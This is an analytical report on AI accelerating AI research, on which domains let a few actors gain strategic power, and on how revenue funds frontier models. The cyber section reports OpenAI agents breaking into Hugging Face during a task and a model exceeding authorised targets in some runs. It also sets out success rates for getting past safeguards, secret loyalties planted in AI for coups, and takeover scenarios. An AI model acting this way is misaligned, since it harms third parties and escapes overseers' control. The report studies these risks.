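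The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output. If each line is as useful and concise as before, all his models imply that output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

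A commenter on Kwa's note points out that if half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, then even coding that took no time could at most double the amount of code. Likewise, an eightfold rise would require that other work had taken up at most an eighth of the time. That seems too little for research, so either extra code can replace some of the other work, or much of the code is less useful than it used to be. A second comment makes the latter plausible by noting that a team may test far more product ideas in code and still find good ones about as often as before.

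Anthropic's other measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. This is a better measure than lines of code because it includes work other than programming. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published neither the list of tasks nor their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

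Putting 26% into the formula gives 1.35, but this leaves out people's supervision of the work Claude leads, which would lower the result, and Claude's help with the other 74%, which would raise it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but the time people have to supervise limits how many such systems a team can use. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

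### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR's 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

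METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, but the method had become less reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to work without it. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true gain. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of the first trial's $150, may also have put some people off. In its February progress report, METR judged that recent models speed developers up materially. The 2025 result therefore no longer applies to current tools, but there is no evidence that people have become better at judging their own speed.

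In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. Speed rises more than value because people do more of the less important tasks when work takes less effort. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the trial's participants were slower when they used tools from about that time. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to treat the survey's estimates with caution, as are the lower estimates from METR's own staff.

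Programming trials don't cover all the work that research involves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the remaining bottleneck lies outside engineering. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat while benchmark scores were rising. If he is right, in-house tests of real work show less progress than public measures do.

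### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Code counts and surveys measure inputs to research. A more direct test is whether models are improving faster than before. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a test, with a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

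In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's reasoning in a review of the February report, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR was harsher about the August report, which it could compare with a private version. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

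METR published this review on 5 November 2026 with its own estimate of the acceleration, which drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to account for other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

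METR reached the 80% partly by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But reasoning models arrived in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a second acceleration a year later.

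In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

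Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

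Public data don't show the pace of progress doubling. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose 20 points in the fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that only Anthropic's staff and METR have seen. The effects of early in-house adoption should appear first in those models, so the public figures are weak evidence against acceleration.

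Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company declares the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models". A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day before the filing, says the model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic calls that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is a forecast for the company's research and the second describes a single model.

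According to thezvi, a doubling would put Anthropic several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*, and a naive extrapolation leads to fully automated AI research in less than a year. The comparison is rough because *AI 2027* counts only progress on algorithms, while the index METR used also rises when a developer trains with more chips.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Research at twice the old speed is not yet a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In their model, a better AI helps researchers to find better algorithms, and these in turn produce a better AI. Whether the process speeds up depends on three quantities multiplied together:

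return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. It tends to be low when researchers have already found the easy ideas. The second quantity is how much research effort rises when AI improves, and the third is how much AI improves when algorithms do. Each improvement leads to a larger one if the product of these three quantities is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

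Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Five points on the index have roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so each doubling of the horizon would have to double research productivity. At 9% a point, each doubling raises productivity by about 54%.

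If the figure is 9% and 15% is needed, the product is about 0.6. An improvement of 10 points would then lead to about 6 more points in the next generation and 3.6 in the one after, adding up to 25 points, including the original 10, by the time the effect died out. AI would make a large and lasting contribution to its own development, but progress would still slow down unless people kept adding researchers and chips.

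The 9% figure is rough, and the true figure is lower if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's volunteers did. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli splits AI's contribution to research into "capability", which he defines narrowly as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency", which is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other. If only efficiency improves, the company has more and more AI workers for the tasks they can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

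He estimates how many times each part doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Sustained acceleration requires both numbers to be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% ranges, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, both extend below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns that this is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one. The share rose from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His answer therefore depends most on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

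The capability estimate may be too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length, and he takes the distribution of lengths from METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. On his central figures, which include the effect of growing compute, the human share would shrink by about 72% in six months. On Anthropic's ratings, the share of work that Claude does not lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August 2026. The measures differ, since people may not let Claude lead a task that it could do only half the time. But the discrepancy suggests that real research contains more work that is hard for AI than METR's tests do.

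His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could make acceleration less likely than he estimates. It doesn't include AI with better judgement than the best human researchers either, which could make acceleration more likely.

### Adopting first and accelerating without end

Early adoption affects how soon a gain in capability speeds up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay separately from the size of the gain, and allows for part of the gain to be lost along the way, for instance while new code waits for review. If each improvement leads to another 1.1 times as large, then after ten rounds the improvements are 2.6 times their original size. This takes two and a half years if each round lasts three months, and ten years if each round lasts a year. But if each improvement leads to one only 0.6 times as large, shorter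 rounds just make the effect die out sooner.

AI research can therefore be the first field to adopt AI without accelerating indefinitely. The evidence for early adoption is strong, and METR's assessment indicates that a substantial acceleration at one company is likely. The evidence that the process could sustain itself comes from two models with weak data. In one model, the process is not currently self-sustaining, and the result of the other is close to even.

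Even an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model-building that are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with choosing a new design. If a program already uses chips at 50% of their theoretical efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

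An acceleration may also stay narrow, because the abilities that improve algorithms need not be those that customers pay for. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI while its value to the wider economy rises much more slowly. A developer could then have models that far surpass its own engineers at speeding up training but are hardly better than last year's at running a hospital ward. Some of the progress would spill over, first into mathematics and other programming, where answers are also easy to check.

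## Whether a few actors can have strategic effect without wide adoption

AI research is one field where a few companies can have a large effect while most firms hardly use AI, and there may be others. One organisation with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model. If those copies can produce a strategic effect by themselves, the effect does not depend on the share of firms that use AI. An intelligence agency with 10,000 AI hackers would count as only one adopter in a survey.

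Adoption matters again when the strategic effect depends on other people. Someone may have to build equipment, obey an order or believe a message, and computing power alone can't make them do it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a definition in which an actor has one when its technology and other advantages are great enough for "complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. The threshold depends on the rest of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from later attacks. A group could therefore do terrible harm without having a decisive strategic advantage.

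The American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 is a useful test case. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route hard.

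In the same discussion, Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead unless AI improved very suddenly. The participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. One participant objected that the team would not have to outproduce everyone, since it could take control of armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a very rich company's assets than that the company would rob the world and get away with it. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anyone expected, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

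Davidson also argues that in a faster takeoff, AI progress has less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage.

Most strategic impact falls far short of world domination. A group that gains the ability to read a rival's messages or shut down the rival's ports already has more power over others.

### What narrow use requires

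Davidson expects AI's impact to grow at different speeds in different domains, depending on regulation and on how much scarce equipment each one needs. A few users are enough when four conditions hold:

- Only a few people have to operate the AI.
- The effect needs little physical equipment besides computers.
- Results come before others can copy the ability or defend against it.
- The people affected don't have to agree or cooperate.

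A small group's success can depend on the cooperation of many other people. Participants in Grace's discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spaniards, and that European diseases had killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find human allies, for instance by advising one side in a war. It may be able to, but an AI that depends on allies can fail if they refuse to help.

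### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks meet the conditions best. A small team can direct them, they need little besides computing power, and they don't require the victims' consent. They meet the condition of fast results least well, because breaking into a network is only the first step towards a strategic effect.

The best public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks and instructs models to attack them. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier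 projections* (2026). It also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy". Its simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

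The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Ten thousand runs at that price would cost about $1.7 million, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

Real networks would be harder to break into than this one. An error in its set-up let the models start further inside than the testers intended. Software protected individual computers, but AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and no security team was looking for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards. However, the models had no human guidance, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

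Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

An attacker also has to stay hidden long enough to use the access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found much less progress in evading detection than in breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

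That last finding is hard to square with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, without human help, to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". A company network with good security controls is a much easier target than a system whose owners have removed every weakness they know how to find.

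Attackers are already using AI against real targets. The Jakarta Post lists AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. The extent of the AI's contribution to these attacks is unclear. Losing services for days can hurt people who depend on them, but it does not give the attacker lasting power over the state.

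### Models for selected users

Developers have limited access to the strongest cyber abilities, including those of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, to a small number of users. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped it write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Few outsiders have checked these figures. If they are roughly right, a few organisations could have attacked a large share of the world's servers before most firms had heard of the model.

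Safeguards only partly separate these users from everyone else. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is rarely enough for an attack, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

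Exclusive access also ends once open-weight models catch up, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A state that gets the best model first may therefore have less than a year to use its advantage, unless its developers pull further ahead.

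An AI can affect outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task, Riley recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. The breach came from internal deployment and involved neither release nor outside adoption. It was a failure of control and gave OpenAI no power over anyone, but a developer could deliberately use the same kind of agents to attack someone.

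OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. In the company's tests, it went outside those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about seven violations.

### Military planning and weapons research

Military planning needs few users, since a single headquarters could have AI compare thousands of plans overnight. It also doesn't require the enemy's consent. Physical equipment is the condition it meets least well, because carrying out a plan takes ships, aircraft and soldiers.

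Better planning therefore multiplies the strength of existing forces. If it makes every unit 10% more effective, an army of 100 units gains the equivalent of ten more, an army of ten gains one, and a small group with no army gains nothing. Narrow use could still decide a war between two well-armed states of similar strength, especially if only one of them had the AI. But that state's officers would have to trust the plans enough to follow them, and its units would need communications fast enough to keep up.

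Equipment is also the main limit on weapons research, and slow results are a close second. The Manhattan Project had fairly few leading scientists but employed more than 100,000 people, most of them to build and run the plants. AI might replace much of the scientists' thinking, but not the enriched uranium or the flight tests that a new missile needs.

Biology needs smaller facilities, so it is a harder test of this argument. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, run by the research organisation Active Site. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set of procedures resembling part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5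 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because a trial of this size with so few successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that. The models used were more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

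In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* was more positive, saying that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both findings could be true, because help with one procedure does not guarantee success in a long series of them. If novices have an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps, only about 11% finish all ten. Raising the chance to 90% lets about 35% finish. A small improvement in reliability could therefore matter a great deal later, even though the trial found no gain on its main outcome.

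A government laboratory is a more worrying user than a novice because it already has trained staff and equipment and could put a model's advice into practice much sooner. A few users there would be enough to have a strategic effect, but only because the state had spent years building the laboratory.

### Persuasion and the seizure of state power

A small team can write messages for millions of people with very little equipment. The main obstacle is that persuasion needs the audience's consent, since people have to pay attention and then change their minds. They also hear from the other side, which may have AI of its own. Persuading five senior officials means reaching fewer people than winning an election does, but officials have advisers and reasons to be suspicious.

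Even when a few people control an AI's message, its reach can depend on wide adoption. If OpenAI secretly trained ChatGPT to favour one candidate, the bias would reach a large audience only because so many people already used the product.

Seizing a state raises a similar problem. Anyone who takes power by force or by abusing an office needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and their refusal is an important protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's jobs.

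"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that persists when the army or government starts using them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

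As long as people hold the weapons, a coup needs their consent, and this is the condition most likely to fail. A plotter with enough armed robots could do without it, but armies would first have to buy the robots, connect them to their command systems and trust them, which could take many years. Someone planning to use the robots' secret loyalty would have to wait for that adoption before acting.

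Wide military adoption could therefore make it easier for a few people to seize power. If AI operated 5% of a country's weapons, the soldiers in charge of the rest could probably stop a coup, but at 80%, whoever controlled the AI might not need those soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, make them refuse to help with coups, and give several institutions access to the best systems. These measures would have to be in place before armies hand much of their work to AI.

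The third danger needs the least adoption. An elected leader who already has supporters might use exclusive access to AI to find legal loopholes, watch opponents and plan each step better than those opponents could. Soldiers and judges could still refuse to cooperate, but the AI might help the leader work out which of them to replace first.

### Ding on the spread of general technologies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main historical case against the importance of early possession in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that, for technologies with many uses, a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads them through its economy. This challenges a common theory that countries rise by dominating a new industry before anyone else.

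In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers more widely, and Japan fell behind. Ding emphasises education systems that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, because a few brilliant inventors can't redesign thousands of factories.

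If AI follows this pattern, a country that invents the best model but uses it in only a few laboratories will eventually lose ground to one that uses a slightly worse model everywhere. This is more plausible because the best models have only a short lead over open-weight models, so other countries can soon get models nearly as good.

The theory applies less well to short conflicts. Ding explains how countries gained or lost economic strength over decades, whereas a cyberattack can succeed overnight. Nuclear weapons gave a few states enormous strategic power without spreading through anyone's economy, although even the American monopoly did not lead to world domination. Ding's evidence also comes from only a few industrial revolutions. His mechanism would weaken if AI could do the work of ordinary engineers, since a country could then spread the technology without first training them.

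### Defenders' adoption as a second curve

The net effect of AI used in an attack depends on how many of the attacker's targets have already adopted defences. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw. But a defender also has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

OpenAI reported 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber to the maintainers of the affected software, along with proposed fixes. Suppose 10,000 organisations are vulnerable to a flaw, and the maintainers publish a fix five months before attackers get a model that can find it. If half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install the fix each month, about 310 (3%) will still be vulnerable when attackers get the model. If only half install it over the whole five months, 5,000 will still be vulnerable, so attackers with the same ability would find many more easy targets.

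Even 310 vulnerable targets may be enough for a criminal who will rob anyone, but a state that wants to disable a particular power company needs that company to be among them. Publishing a fix also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw is, so users who are slow to install it can be worse off than before.

Haigh wants organisations to install fixes within hours, remove from the internet any old systems that nobody can protect, use stronger logins and rehearse their response to an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledges that none of this is new. The tools exist, but many organisations have yet to use them. Defence is therefore slowed by the same purchasing delays, old software and staff shortages that slow adoption elsewhere, while attackers can act without approval from the organisations they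 target.

Restricting access can help defenders by giving them the model first. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. But it can also slow defenders down. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, because OpenAI tightened its limits. A small firm without vetted access may have to wait for a security company to sell it a product.

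### Where a few users are enough

Based on evidence from 2026, cyber operations are the only one of these domains where a few users with little besides computing power could plausibly have a serious strategic effect soon. Even there, they seem unlikely to gain a lasting advantage over a well-defended state without a much longer lead. In the other domains, a small group also needs forces, laboratories, an audience or a state that has already adopted AI.

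| Domain | Could a few users be enough? | What else decides the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes, for serious damage | How quickly defenders fix flaws and detect intruders |
| Military planning | Only for a state that is already well armed | Whether its forces can carry out the plans |
| Weapons research | Only with skilled staff and a laboratory, and usually over years | Materials, tests and production |
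| Persuasion | For a few chosen targets, perhaps | Whether people listen, and how many use the AI product |
| Seizure of state power | Rarely, while people hold the weapons | How far armies and ministries have handed their work to AI |

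## Whether adoption and revenue speed up frontier capability

A powerful model can have a strategic effect even if only a few people use it, but someone has to pay to build it. Much of the money comes from ordinary customers or from investors who expect more customers. Capability may therefore improve faster if adoption is wide than if it is slow.

### From customers to chips and back

Suppose an insurer starts using an AI model to assess claims. The insurer pays the developer by the amount of text the model processes, so the developer's revenue rises within weeks. The developer shows this growth to investors, raises money and orders more chips. When the chips arrive, researchers use them to run experiments and train a better model. The better model can do more of the insurer's work, so the insurer buys more of the developer's service.

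| Link | Rough delay | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Use brings in revenue | Up to a month | Price cuts, free use |
| Revenue raises investors' expectations | Up to a quarter, though expectations may come first | Doubts about future growth |
| Investors' money pays for chip orders | A few months | Fear of ordering too much |
| Suppliers deliver working data centres | One to two years | Shortages of chips or electricity |
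| Researchers train and test a better model | Several months | Customers' demand for the same chips, small gains from more training, safety pauses |
| The better model attracts more use | Weeks for existing customers, years for many others | A rival's better model, slow adoption |

The delivery time comes from Amodei, and most of the other figures are rough estimates. A full cycle takes about two years at best, mostly because data centres are slow to build.

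Use can grow faster than revenue when prices fall. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

Investment can also exceed revenue for years. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That was more than six times its total revenue since the start of 2023. The largest technology companies can pay for AI out of their profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services. As of February, Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) planned up to $185 billion and Meta planned up to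 $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026).

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic pays some of the money they invest back to them for cloud services. If they lost confidence in AI, Anthropic could lose funding, computing power and sales at the same time.

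### The loop through data

Adoption also produces training data. When a programmer rejects a model's code, the AI developer can find out what was wrong and train the next version to avoid the mistake. This doesn't require building a data centre first, so it may take only weeks or months.

Usage data helps most with rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions, a developer that runs 100,000 of its own tests will see it about once, while 10 million customer sessions will contain it about 100 times. Another 10 million sessions would mostly repeat faults the developer already knows about.

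Contracts and privacy rules can break this loop. Business customers often forbid developers from training on their data, although these customers' work is some of the hardest to imitate in a laboratory. thezvi mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable when explaining Anthropic's weak third quarter, so a developer that keeps more data may lose some of the customers who produce it.

Rivals can learn from the same use. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That share of the first nine months' revenue is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Selling access to Claude may therefore reduce Anthropic's lead while also paying for its next model. How much either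 effect matters is unknown, because developers publish little about what they learn from use.

### Ordering chips before anyone knows the demand

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Its annual revenue had reached about $10 billion and was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To have enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue, Anthropic would have to order the data centres one or two years in advance and commit to paying about $1 trillion a year for five years.

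If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue would fall even further short if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, reaching $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would cover only a tenth of the bill.

Amodei is more confident about when powerful AI will exist than about when customers will pay for it. He therefore orders enough computing power to support revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn some customers away. Slow adoption, or even the possibility of it, can thus slow capability, because a cautious developer orders fewer chips today and has fewer for research in two years.

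Patel objected that a developer with a "country of geniuses" would not have to wait for hesitant customers, because the AI workers could start their own companies or work on AI research. Amodei replied that the AI workers might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and the developer would go bankrupt in the meantime. This is a reason not to order too much compute before such an AI exists. It is a less convincing reason for caution afterwards, when the developer could put the AI to work without waiting for customers.

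He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more progress than spending $300 billion, though he accepted it would bring some more. If he is right, spending cautiously sacrifices less capability than the difference in spending suggests.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic published its finances in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public for the first time.

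| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | About $3.4 billion | About $5.6 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of those costs | About $1.40 | $2.08 | About $1.70 |
| Operating result | Loss of about $1.7 billion | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |

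Revenue would multiply by about 36 in a year if it grew 144% a quarter, and by about 4.6 if it grew 47% a quarter. The first two computing costs follow from figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the third follows from the nine-month increase that Financial Express reports.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss was partly the result of ordering too little computing capacity. The company links its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, when it was much smaller. It says demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. It had to buy extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more, and named this as the main reason for the loss. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

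Anthropic's annual results up to 2025 should be audited, but its quarterly figures for 2026 probably are not. American rules require a company going public to provide audited accounts for full years, while quarterly results are normally unaudited. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its cover that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

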